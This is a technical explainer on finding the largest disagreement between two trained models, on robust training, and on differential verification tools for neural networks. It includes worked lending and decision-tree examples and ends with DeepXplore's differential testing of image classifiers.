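# Finding where two trained models disagree most, and training a model to minimise its worst-case loss

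## What do the two methods do, and how do they differ?

Deviation maximisation and robust training are easy to confuse because both search for a worst case by taking a maximum over possible inputs. Deviation maximisation looks for the inputs on which the outputs of two finished models differ most, so that someone can examine the difference. Robust training adjusts a single model to make its errors as small as possible under the worst inputs or data it might be given.

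A model is a function f that turns an input x, such as the figures on a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of approval. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, θ. Training adjusts θ using examples, and in a trained model θ no longer changes. An example usually has a label y, the output that whoever compiled the data considers correct. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output for x is, assuming y is correct. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimise the average loss over the examples.

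A low average can coexist with a very bad result on one input. In image classifiers, the best-known case, a change too small for a person to notice can flip the predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, that such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so testing on typical noise does not reveal them. Tabular models have a related problem, since an unusual combination of features may produce an unexpected output because the training data held nothing like that combination.

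### The largest disagreement between two finished models

The term "maximum deviation" comes from Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who proposed it as a tool for assessing the safety of a predictive model. Their problem is:

maximise D(f(x), f0(x)) over all x in C

The model under assessment is f. The reference model, f0, is a finished model that stands for expected or safe behaviour. It can be a simple constant, an established credit score, or the version of a product already in use. The deviation measure D takes two outputs and returns a non-negative number. The certification set C contains the inputs to be searched. The maximum deviation is the largest value of D for any input in C.

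Comparing the final answers of two yes-or-no classifiers only shows whether they agree, so Wei and colleagues compare the scores that come before the final cut-off. In their case studies, D is the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities, so outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a deviation of 0.7. They consider it reasonable for D to be zero when the outputs agree and never to shrink as the outputs move further apart. They also suggest that D may be symmetric, so that it favours neither model. A loss differs from D because it compares an output with a label, which counts as the right answer.

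The certification set C should hold every input that the model might conceivably receive, however improbable. One example in the paper is a human body temperature of 27°C, which is severe hypothermia but not impossible. The set may also extend beyond the training data, for example when a model trained on men's records will be used on women's. For data with many dimensions, where most points in the input space resemble nothing real, the paper suggests taking all points within a distance r of some recorded input. At r = 0 this is the dataset itself, and as r grows it approaches the entire input space.

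Wei and colleagues deliberately use the worst case over C rather than an average over likely inputs. They argue that harmful outputs often arise because the data did not cover the situations that produce them, so a safety assessment should depend as little as possible on the distribution of the data. The resulting number is conservative. Mathematically convenient sets can also include impossible inputs, and the largest deviation may occur at one of them.

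### The smallest worst-case loss

Robust training starts from a labelled dataset and a family of possible models. The standard formulation for changes to single inputs comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation set S contains the changes δ that the model must withstand. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, these are all the changes that move each feature of the input by at most a small amount ε. For an image, every pixel value may shift slightly at the same time. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that produces the highest loss for a given example and parameters, which Mądry and colleagues identify with the problem of attacking a network. The outer minimisation then searches for parameters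 that keep the loss low even under the most damaging changes. Mądry and colleagues trace formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The formula takes the maximum loss for each example and then averages these maxima, so it does not minimise the single largest loss across all examples. An example that the model cannot get right under attack still counts towards the average, but training may leave its loss high if that lowers the loss on the others.

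The worst case can also be taken over whole populations. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on models that fail on particular groups, describes distributionally robust learning as minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution in an "uncertainty set". One such set contains every subpopulation that makes up a given share α of the training data. Choosing the worst subpopulation changes which inputs count towards the loss, but not the inputs themselves. Robust training is therefore a family of problems, and defining one requires specifying the set over which the loss is maximised.

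### What varies, what needs labels and what comes out

Wei and colleagues write that robust training learns a model that minimises some worst-case loss, whereas they aim to find regions where "two already trained models differ significantly".

Deviation maximisation fixes the parameters of both models and varies only x. Robust training varies both the model's parameters θ and the change δ, while the labelled data, the loss and the perturbation set stay fixed. The worst δ depends on θ and may change whenever θ is updated, so the search for it has to be repeated after each update.

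When θ is held fixed, the inner half of robust training is much like deviation maximisation. Both take a fixed model and search a set of inputs for the one with the highest score. The score is a loss in robust training and a distance between two outputs in deviation maximisation. Robust training then uses the input it has found to change θ and searches again, while deviation maximisation stops and leaves the input for a person to study.

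Finding where two models disagree requires no labels, because it only involves comparing their outputs, though training the models may have required them. Wei and colleagues built their certification sets around the test portions of their datasets and observe that an unlabelled dataset would have worked as well. Robust training does need labels, because its loss contains y, but it needs only the label of the original example. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out the advantage that nobody has to label the shifted input x + δ.

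Even this requirement can be met with fewer labels than the formula suggests. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy (the share of test examples still classified correctly under attack) by 21.7%. That was over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

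Robust training also produces a new model (a new θ), whereas deviation maximisation produces the maximum deviation and the inputs that attain it. Wei and colleagues consider those inputs to be of as much practical interest as the maximum itself. They also think it overly simplistic to treat maximum deviation as one more metric to optimise when selecting a model, since two models may differ for valid reasons. A lower loss is better by construction, at least if the labels are sound, but a lower deviation is better only to the extent that the reference model deserves to be copied.

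### Four combinations

The contrast in Wei's paper combines two distinctions that don't always go together: whether a model is being evaluated or trained, and whether its outputs are judged against labels or a reference model. Together, these distinctions give four kinds of problem. Deviation maximisation evaluates a model against a reference model, while robust training trains a model against labels, so the two methods differ in both respects.

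| | Judged by labels | Judged by a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluating** (parameters fixed) | Robustness verification: is f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S? | Deviation maximisation: how large does D(f(x), f0(x)) get over x in C? |
| **Training** (parameters vary) | Robust training: choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S | Reference-relative training: choose θ to minimise the average of max D(f(x + δ), f0(x)) over δ in S |

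Robustness verification leaves a model unchanged and tries to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer. Brau and colleagues make the division between the rows explicit in comparing defences. Adversarial training, in which a search supplies the worst change to each training input, makes a model more robust but certifies nothing, while formal verification provides certification without improving robustness. The division is not absolute, because the networks in their tutorial are designed to provide both robustness and certification.

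Papers differ on what the unchanged answer should be. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) requires the prediction to equal the true label y for every input within the allowed distance, which is the version in the table. Brau and colleagues require only that it equal the model's own prediction at the original input, so their version needs no label. They acknowledge that such a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong model may stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. To account for correctness, they define robust accuracy as the probability that an example is both correctly classified and stable.

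The two columns are closely related. Wei and colleagues describe robustness verification as essentially a special case of their problem, in which the reference model is a constant. In this case, C is the small neighbourhood of one example, f0 returns that example's label everywhere in it, and D is 0 for matching classes and 1 otherwise. The maximum deviation is then 0 exactly when the model is robust and correct there. In the general problem, the reference can vary with x and the search covers a much larger region. Wei and colleagues also note that evaluations of verification methods have mostly stayed within a radius of 0.1 or less in normalised features.

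The remaining cell, reference-relative training, has working examples. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for hardening CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and texts into vectors. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder and trains a new encoder so that its output at the worst perturbed version of each image stays close to the frozen encoder's output at the clean image. The objective uses no labels. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) starts from a labelled worst-case training problem and replaces the loss against y with a distance to a reference model, which moves the problem from the left column to the right.

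Deviation maximisation gives both models the same input, as does related work on proving two networks equivalent, such as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The objective of Schlarmann and colleagues instead gives the perturbed image to the new encoder and the clean image to the original one. This is necessary because the original encoder's output on a perturbed image is the fault they want to remove. A new encoder that meets the objective well should therefore disagree strongly with the original wherever an attack on the original succeeds, so a large maximum deviation between the two would be a sign that the training had worked.

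Everything in the right-hand column depends on the reference, just as everything in the left-hand column depends on the labels. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which proves limits on how far two neural networks can differ, explicitly assumes that the reference network, including its confidence, is trustworthy, and nothing in the calculation checks this assumption.

### A worked example

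Suppose a lender scores each applicant's debt burden as a number x between 0 and 1 and approves the application if x is at most some threshold t. In six labelled past cases, the correct decision was approval at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.55, and denial at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.9. The recorded score may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction.

With t = 0.6, the rule gets all six cases right as recorded, but it gets two wrong under the worst allowed shift. The applicant at 0.55 can move to 0.65 and be denied, and the applicant at 0.65 can move to 0.55 and be approved. With t = 0.5, the rule makes one ordinary error, denying the applicant at 0.55. This is also its only worst-case error, because the applicant at 0.65 would still be denied after moving to 0.55.

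Robust training on these data would look for the threshold t with the fewest worst-case errors. That number cannot be zero, because the cases at 0.55 and 0.65 have opposite labels and are only 0.1 apart, and each can move by 0.1. The minimum is one, which any threshold from 0.4 up to but not including 0.55 achieves. Ordinary training would look for a threshold with no errors on the recorded figures, which requires t to be from 0.55 up to but not including 0.65. The two ranges do not overlap, so no threshold is best by both standards on this dataset.

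Minimising the worst case over populations favours t = 0.6 instead. If the set of populations contains every pair of the six applicants, the worst pair for t = 0.5 includes the applicant at 0.55 and has an error rate of one half. For t = 0.6, every pair has an error rate of zero.

Deviation maximisation takes both rules as fixed. If approval is 1, denial is 0, D is the absolute difference and C is the whole range from 0 to 1, then the maximum deviation is 1, and the two rules reach it exactly where 0.5 < x ≤ 0.6. Finding that interval requires only the two thresholds, not labels or past cases. The maximum is nearly useless here because any two different thresholds in this range would also give 1, which is the reason to compare scores instead of final answers where scores exist. The interval is more informative because the lender can use it to choose which applications to review.

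It does not show the lender which rule is right. On the past cases, t = 0.6 does better on the recorded figures and t = 0.5 does better under shifts. "Worst-case error" also has more than one definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that researchers compare a model's output at a shifted input with three things: the model's own output before the shift, the correct label of the original input, or the correct answer at the shifted input. The counts above use the label of the original input, as robust training normally does. The next count assumes that the correct policy is to approve up to 0.6 at every x.

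| Output at the shifted input compared with | Errors at t = 0.6 | Errors at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own output before the shift | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| the correct label of the original input | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| the correct answer at the shifted input | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The ranking reverses in the last row. The rule with t = 0.6 is now the correct policy, so it makes no errors, yet the usual worst-case loss still counts two. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* treats it as a drawback of the usual definition that a perfectly correct classifier can have a positive worst-case loss. Diochnos and colleagues give conditions under which the definitions agree. The main one is that a small shift never changes the correct answer, which is plausible for imperceptibly altered photographs but false for applicants close to a cut-off.

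The right row for the lender depends on what a shift represents. If the shift is a recording error, the applicant's true burden has not changed, so the original label still applies and t = 0.5 is the safer rule. If the applicant's debts have really changed, the correct label changes with them and t = 0.6 is right throughout. The two rules disagree on the same interval in both cases.

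## How can the largest disagreement between two models be computed or bounded?

The lender in the last example could find every disagreement by comparing two thresholds. That isn't enough for models with dozens of features, so finding the maximum deviation requires an algorithm, and which one to use depends on the structure of the two models.

Evaluating both models at any one input in the certification set gives a lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as the deviation there. An upper bound is harder to get because it must hold for every input in the set, including those not evaluated. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact maximum. If the certification set is a finite dataset, evaluating both models on every row finds the maximum, but any larger set with continuous features contains infinitely many inputs, which can't all be evaluated.

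Wei and colleagues treat each class of model separately, assuming full knowledge of each model's structure and parameters. For the simple models usually called interpretable, they can compute the largest disagreement exactly and quickly. For more complicated models, they only bound it.

### Two decision trees

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to single features, such as whether a debt-to-income ratio exceeds 52%, until the input arrives at a leaf, which holds a fixed output. Each leaf therefore covers a box in the input space, with a range of values for every feature. Where a leaf of f overlaps a leaf of f0, both outputs are constant, so the deviation is the same throughout the overlap. This reduces the search to a finite list:

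max of D(f(x), f0(x)) over x in C = max of D(output of leaf l, output of leaf m) over all pairs (l, m) that overlap inside C

Suppose there is one feature x between 0 and 1. The tree f gives 0.9 up to 0.3, 0.6 from there up to 0.7, and 0.2 beyond. The reference f0 gives 0.8 up to 0.5 and 0.3 beyond. With D as the absolute difference, the six pairs of leaves are:

| | f = 0.9 (x ≤ 0.3) | f = 0.6 (0.3 < x ≤ 0.7) | f = 0.2 (x > 0.7) |
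|---|---|---|---|
| **f0 = 0.8** (x ≤ 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.2 | no overlap |
| **f0 = 0.3** (x > 0.5) | no overlap | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Four of the six pairs overlap, and the maximum deviation is 0.3, which occurs everywhere on 0.5 < x ≤ 0.7. Leaving out the overlap check would give 0.6, the gap between 0.9 and 0.3, but the trees never produce those two outputs for the same input.

If the trees have L and L0 leaves, there are at most L × L0 pairs to compare, so two trees with 50 leaves each need at most 2,500 comparisons. Each overlap check is also fast, because two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap in every feature. If the certification set is a collection of boxes around recorded inputs, a pair counts if its overlap intersects any of them. The method requires every test in the trees to involve a single feature, because a tree that tests a weighted sum of features has leaves with slanted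 sides, and the overlap check doesn't work for those.

### An additive model against a tree

An additive model computes one term for each feature, adds the terms up and converts the sum into an output:

f(x) = g⁻¹(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d))

Logistic regression is the best-known case. Its terms are linear, their sum s is a log-odds, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts s into a probability. Wei and colleagues also use Explainable Boosting Machines, additive models in which each term is a step function learned from data.

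When the reference is a decision tree, the algorithm handles one leaf at a time. The reference output is constant within a leaf, so the deviation is largest where f is at its maximum or minimum. Each feature can vary over its range in the leaf independently of the others, so the maximum of f is the sum of the maximums of its separate terms, and the minimum is the sum of their minimums. This reduces a d-dimensional problem to d one-dimensional problems, which the algorithm solves twice for each leaf, once for the maximum and once for the minimum.

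In a leaf where the reference gives a probability of 0.65, a model f with two features might have one term that ranges from −1 to 2 and another that ranges from −0.5 to 1. The log-odds then range from −1.5 to 3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.18 and 0.95. These differ from 0.65 by 0.47 and 0.30, so the maximum deviation for this leaf is 0.47, at the low end.

The conversion has to come before the comparison. A probability of 0.65 corresponds to a log-odds of 0.62, which is 2.12 from −1.5 and 2.38 from 3. The disagreement in log-odds would therefore be greatest at the high end. The choice of D affects both which input the method returns and the size of the deviation.

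Wei and colleagues prove this result under several assumptions. The function that converts the sum to the output must be increasing. D must be zero when the two outputs are equal and must not decrease as they move apart. The model cannot contain terms that depend on two features jointly, so the experiments used Explainable Boosting Machines with such interactions switched off.

The certification set must also allow every permitted value of one feature to occur with every permitted value of the others. This is the least realistic of the assumptions, since a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, are arithmetically related. If the true set does not have this form, the smallest box that contains it still gives an upper bound, though the bound may be too high. For linear models, the set only needs to be convex.

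The difference between two additive models is itself additive, so finding their largest disagreement takes only one maximisation and one minimisation over the whole certification set. This requires D to depend only on the difference between the models' sums, so two logistic regressions are compared in log-odds instead of probabilities. Wei and colleagues leave other ways of comparing two additive models to future work.

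The running time grows in proportion to the number of features. A categorical feature needs one evaluation per category, a step function one per step, and a straight line only two, at its endpoints. In the experiments, adding steps to an Explainable Boosting Machine hardly changed its maximum deviation, while larger coefficients in a logistic regression raised it. Wei and colleagues explain that extra steps may add resolution to a term without widening the range of its values, and the maximum depends only on the extremes of that range.

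### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, by averaging them in a random forest or adding them in gradient boosting. Comparing leaves still works in principle, because both models are constant wherever one leaf from each of the K trees in f overlaps with one leaf from the reference tree. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since twenty trees with ten leaves each and a reference tree with eight leaves give up to 8 × 10²⁰, although many of these contain no inputs.

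Wei and colleagues build on earlier work on verifying tree ensembles and compute the maximum deviation by searching a graph. Each leaf is a node, and an edge joins any two leaves that overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique of K + 1 nodes contains exactly one leaf from each tree. Because leaves are boxes, leaves that all overlap in pairs also share a common region, so each such clique corresponds to a region with a known deviation. The maximum deviation is the largest deviation over all cliques of this size.

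The search builds cliques one leaf at a time, starting with the smallest tree, which is typically the reference. At each step it computes an upper bound on the deviation that the current branch of the search could still reach. From each tree not yet covered, it takes the leaf that would raise the deviation most, among those that overlap every leaf chosen so far. The value is only an upper bound because these leaves need not overlap one another, so there may be no input that reaches all of them.

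For instance, suppose f averages three trees, and the search has chosen a reference leaf with value 0.3 and a leaf with value 0.7 from one tree of f. If the highest compatible leaves in the other two trees are 0.9 and 0.8, then f cannot exceed 0.8 in this branch and the deviation cannot exceed 0.5. If a complete clique elsewhere has already produced a deviation of 0.55, the search can abandon the branch. Every complete clique is a real region of the input space, so its deviation is a lower bound on the maximum. Stopping the search early still gives an interval that contains the maximum.

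Wei and colleagues trained random forests on the Adult Income dataset, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared them with a reference tree with eight leaves. They stopped each computation of the maximum deviation after two hours and used the best bounds found by then. The upper bound fell as the number of trees in the forest rose, and they suggest this may be because averaging over more trees makes the model smoother. On a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club, the upper bound stayed at about 0.7 regardless of the number of trees.

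An upper bound that falls as forests grow guarantees a tighter limit on the larger forests' deviation. It shows that the maximum deviation also fell only when the bounds for the smaller forests were close to exact, because a loose bound can fall while the true value stays the same. Lower bounds became harder to find as the forests grew, so the true maximum for the largest forests could be well below the upper bound. Single trees behaved differently from forests. On the income data, trees with nine or ten leaves had a maximum deviation of only 0.114, while trees with many more leaves reached high values.

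### Black boxes

When an assessor can run a model but not look inside it, the only option is to choose inputs, evaluate both models and keep the largest deviation found. Wei and colleagues borrow a method from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to allocate a limited number of trials. The method divides the certification set into ever smaller cells and makes more of its queries where a large deviation still seems possible.

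The measure of success is simple regret, the true maximum minus the best value found after q queries. If both models are black boxes, and their difference satisfies a weak smoothness condition, the regret is at most of the order

(ln q / q)^(1/(v + 2))

where v describes how much of the certification set has values close to the maximum. A small v means that few regions compete with the true maximum, which makes it easier to locate.

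The second bound assumes that someone knows how to divide the certification set into a few pieces within which each model changes smoothly. Smoothness here means that the outputs at two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between them raised to the power β. In a decision tree the pieces are the leaves and c is zero. In a linear model the whole space is one piece and β is 1. Overlaying the pieces of f on those of f0 produces π smaller pieces in which the difference between the models is smooth too. Dividing the queries equally among these pieces gives a regret of at most the order

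(π / q)^(β/(d + 2β))

where d is the number of features. The improvement comes from the exponent. Within a smooth piece v cannot exceed d/β, whereas a model that may jump anywhere can have a far larger v.

With two features and β = 1, the exponent is 1/4, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries. If v were 10 for a pair of black boxes, the exponent would be 1/12, and halving the bound would take over 4,000 times as many. High dimensions remain a problem even when the pieces are known. With 20 features, the exponent falls to 1/22, and halving the bound takes about four million times as many queries.

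If only one of the two models has known pieces, the guarantee is no better than for two black boxes, because the other model may jump anywhere. The improved bound also requires D to be the difference between the outputs or a rescaled version of it. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how fast the search improves but don't give a numerical upper bound on the maximum. In practice, a black-box search yields an input and a lower bound on the maximum, as do the searches run on image and language models.

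### Equivalence of neural networks

Wei and colleagues offer no exact or tailored method for neural networks. They consider approximating a network f with a simpler model. If D obeys the triangle inequality, the maximum deviation between f and the reference is at most the maximum deviation between f and the simpler model plus the maximum deviation between the simpler model and the reference. But this requires a guarantee that the simpler model is close to f at every input. They know of no explanation method that provides one, and proving it might be no easier than solving the original problem.

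Wei and colleagues also write that a solution for verifying two networks "remains for future work", but one already existed for an important kind of pair. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) presents a tool that proves limits on the difference between two neural networks with the same arrangement of neurons but different weights. Compression usually produces such a pair, for example when someone rounds a network's weights so that it fits on a small device. NeuroDiff was not designed for other kinds of reference model, such as decision trees, or for the much larger sets of inputs that Wei and colleagues' general problem also allows.

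Research on pairs of networks usually asks a yes-or-no question about a region X of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* sets out two standard versions:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every x in X, the outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε, so the maximum deviation over X is below ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every x in X, both networks give their highest score to the same class.

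Two networks with nearly identical scores can still choose different classes when the leading scores are close together, and two networks whose scores are far apart can choose the same class on every input.

Deciding either question is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Earlier work proved this for ε-equivalence, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves it for Top-1 equivalence. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running both networks on one input. Proving that no counterexample exists is hard, because a method that always did this quickly could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. Comparing two decision trees, by contrast, never takes more than L × L0 comparisons.

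The hardness result concerns exact answers in the worst case. A tool can still quickly compute an upper bound that may be higher than the true maximum. If the bound is below ε, the proof is complete. If not, the tool splits the region in half and computes a bound for each half, which is usually tighter.

### Following the difference layer by layer

Bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference between two networks, because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose a neuron multiplies x by 2 in one network and by 2.1 in the other, with x between −1 and 1. The separate ranges are −2 to 2 and −2.1 to 2.1, and subtracting them gives a difference of up to 4.1, as if x could be 1 in one network and −1 in the other. The actual difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

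Differential verification carries the difference itself through the network. Let the values entering a layer be u in one network and u′ in the other, and let the weights be W and W′. Ignoring the constants, the difference after multiplication is

Wu − W′u′ = W(u − u′) + (W − W′)u′

The term W(u − u′) is the difference inherited from earlier layers, and (W − W′)u′ is the difference that this layer adds. The inherited part is zero at the input. If the weights are similar, every layer adds little, so the total difference may remain small even when each model's outputs vary widely.

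The step that replaces negative values with zero makes the difference between the two neurons harder to bound. If both neurons are positive, their difference is unchanged, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. If one is positive and the other negative, the new difference lies between zero and the old one. When a neuron is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others, no single linear formula describes the result, so the tool has to use bounds that cover every possibility. The slack in these bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

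Paulsen and Wang demonstrate the effect on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. The second network is a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Both inputs range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Proved range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Follow the difference, with constant limits at uncertain neurons | −3.11 to 2.56 |
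| Follow the difference, with limits that vary with the values entering the neuron | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| As above, with new variables for some uncertain neurons | −1.65 to 1.18 |

ReluDiff, an earlier tool by Paulsen and others, tracks the difference using constant bounds, and this accounts for most of the improvement. NeuroDiff replaces the constants with linear bounds, which retain some information about how the difference depends on the input. It also introduces variables for the difference at selected neurons, so that the same uncertainty can partly cancel when it reappears in later layers. Each variable adds computing time, and adding one for every uncertain neuron can make the result worse, so NeuroDiff uses rules of thumb to choose which neurons get one.

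Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster and five times more accurate than ReluDiff on 49 networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and image classification. NeuroDiff returns either "verified" or "undetermined", so a failed proof leaves open whether a large difference exists.

### VeryDiff

*Revisiting Differential Verification* introduces a newer tool, VeryDiff, which represents ranges as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a central number plus a weighted sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share the same terms, so the variation they have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. VeryDiff calculates one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, which starts at zero. At the step that sets negative values to zero, the matching neuron in each network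 may be always positive, always negative or uncertain, which makes nine cases. VeryDiff carries the difference forward without new approximation in six of them and adds a term to cover the error in the other three.

If the final range of the difference is within ε, VeryDiff has proved ε-equivalence. Otherwise it splits the region along the input that seems to influence the bounds most. This procedure is not guaranteed to reach an answer, but in tests with a limit of two minutes per question it proved more cases of ε-equivalence than any competing tool. One test used 306 questions about collision-avoidance networks from which researchers had pruned 5% to 30% of the neurons. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 cases and found counterexamples in 153. The best competitor, the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, proved equivalence in 121 and found counterexamples in 150. On networks that recognise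 handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases and α,β-CROWN in 175.

α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks, probably because it begins with an attack that looks for bad inputs directly. A search of that kind can quickly establish that a large difference exists, and differential verification is better at proving that none does.

To isolate the benefit of following the difference, the VeryDiff paper also reports runs in which the tool subtracts the two separate zonotopes instead. The table gives the number of equivalence proofs.

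| Property | Networks | Difference followed | Difference not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | Collision avoidance, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| ε-equivalence | Digits, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| ε-equivalence | Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Digits, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |

Following the difference barely changed the count for the collision-avoidance networks, probably because they have only five inputs and repeated splitting covers a five-dimensional region fairly well by itself. The gain was large for the digit networks, which have 784 inputs (one per pixel), even after retraining had changed the weights.

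For Top-1 equivalence, the extra work hurt performance overall. If the original network scores class A only just above class B on some input, a proof that the two networks' scores differ by at most 0.1 doesn't rule out the second network scoring B higher. Top-1 equivalence has to hold at such inputs however small the margin, so a bound on the difference rarely helps unless it is zero. *Revisiting Differential Verification* argues that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, not just to zonotopes.

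Its proposed remedy is a weaker property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the second network to agree only where the original has a confidence of at least δ. Confidence here is the top class's value after softmax converts the network's scores into numbers that sum to 1. A confidence of δ means that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 at δ = 0.9. If the tool can prove that no lead changes by more than 2 between the networks, then both must choose the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least 0.9. At δ = 0.5 the guaranteed lead is zero, so the confidence threshold no longer makes equivalence easier to prove.

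The tests of this property used 40 small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, pruned and then retrained. They covered much larger regions than the digit tests did, reaching up to three standard deviations for the normalised inputs. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 of 1,600 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. It disproved it in another 1,427 by finding a real input on which the original network was confident and the pruned one disagreed. Following the difference helped less here than for ε-equivalence. It allowed VeryDiff to complete seven more proofs but prevented it from completing three others, though it sometimes made a proof hundreds of times faster.

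### The size of network that these tools can handle

The largest networks in the VeryDiff tests had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, about 3,000 in all. The input regions for these networks were small, allowing either a slight change to every pixel of a reference image or larger changes to a few chosen pixels. One of the Top-1 tests left out the original and pruned versions of the largest digit network because they required too much computation. The networks used for proofs over wide regions of the input space had between 40 and 160 hidden neurons.

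VeryDiff's advantage shrank when networks had four hidden layers instead of two, because each layer adds approximation error. *Revisiting Differential Verification* suggests making networks wider rather than deeper if they are going to be verified. The advantage also shrank as the two networks' weights became more different, so a heavily pruned or retrained network is harder to compare with its original, although its behaviour is also more likely to have changed. None of the available equivalence tools rigorously accounts for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, so their proofs strictly apply only to idealised networks that compute with exact numbers.

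### Proofs that cover most inputs instead of all

One response to these difficulties is to limit the difference on a set share of inputs rather than on all of them. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that a worst-case requirement is often too strict for compressed networks, since an excessive difference on a single input fails the test. It also notes that a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Its alternative, ε-γ similarity, requires the outputs to differ by at most ε on a share of at least γ of the region.

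SimCert propagates the difference through both networks, as NeuroDiff does, to get two linear functions of the input that bound the difference from below and above. It then computes a lower bound on the probability that the difference stays within ε. Earlier probabilistic methods did this with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a random variable. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. This gives a tighter bound because compression errors tend to have low variance.

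Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a difference that lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. Both bounds are very cautious. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56, so the true probability is at least 0.78. This direct calculation is easy with one input, but with hundreds it requires a volume that is much harder to compute, so a general inequality becomes useful even though its bound is looser.

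For networks that have lost neurons, SimCert inserts dummy neurons that output zero, so that the layers line up again. Li and colleagues present this as an advance over existing differential tools, but their claim that those tools cannot handle pruning is too broad. Paulsen and Wang had already pointed out that setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero represents its removal, and VeryDiff's tests mostly used pruned networks. SimCert's probabilistic guarantee is the more substantial novelty. Li and colleagues report that it holds over larger regions than earlier methods' guarantees on collision-avoidance, digit and small-photograph benchmarks.

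A certificate with γ = 0.99 places no limit on the difference in the remaining 1% of the region. ε-γ similarity measures that share by volume, so the 1% is a poor guide to how often real inputs will fall there. Wei and colleagues warn that a measure less conservative than the worst case may give a weaker safety guarantee. That may be acceptable for a compressed image classifier, but for a collision-avoidance system the uncovered 1% could include the encounters that matter most.

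## How are disagreements found in image and language models?

Tools for differential verification have handled networks of up to about 3,000 neurons. The image classifiers and language models in everyday use are far larger, so researchers search for disagreements between them without trying to prove a limit on their size. Such a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum deviation, because it may miss larger disagreements.

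### Altering an image until the networks disagree

The idea comes from software engineering. Differential testing runs several programs that should do the same job on the same input, and a difference between their outputs suggests that at least one of them has a fault. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this as a way round the lack of a reference for the correct output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks with the following procedure:

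1. Take an unlabelled image x that all the networks put in the same class c, and pick one network j at random.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective below.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective, within limits that keep the image realistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until network j chooses a different class from the others, and save the image.

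The objective is

(sum of F_k(x) over the other networks) − λ₁ F_j(x) + λ₂ n(x)

where F_k(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c. Raising the first two parts keeps the other networks confident in c while network j loses confidence in it.

The last part, n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test image has yet activated. Pei and colleagues added it because a search for differences alone may keep finding variants of one fault. In one run on handwritten digits, including n(x) reduced the differences found from 871 to 776, but the images changed more from their originals.

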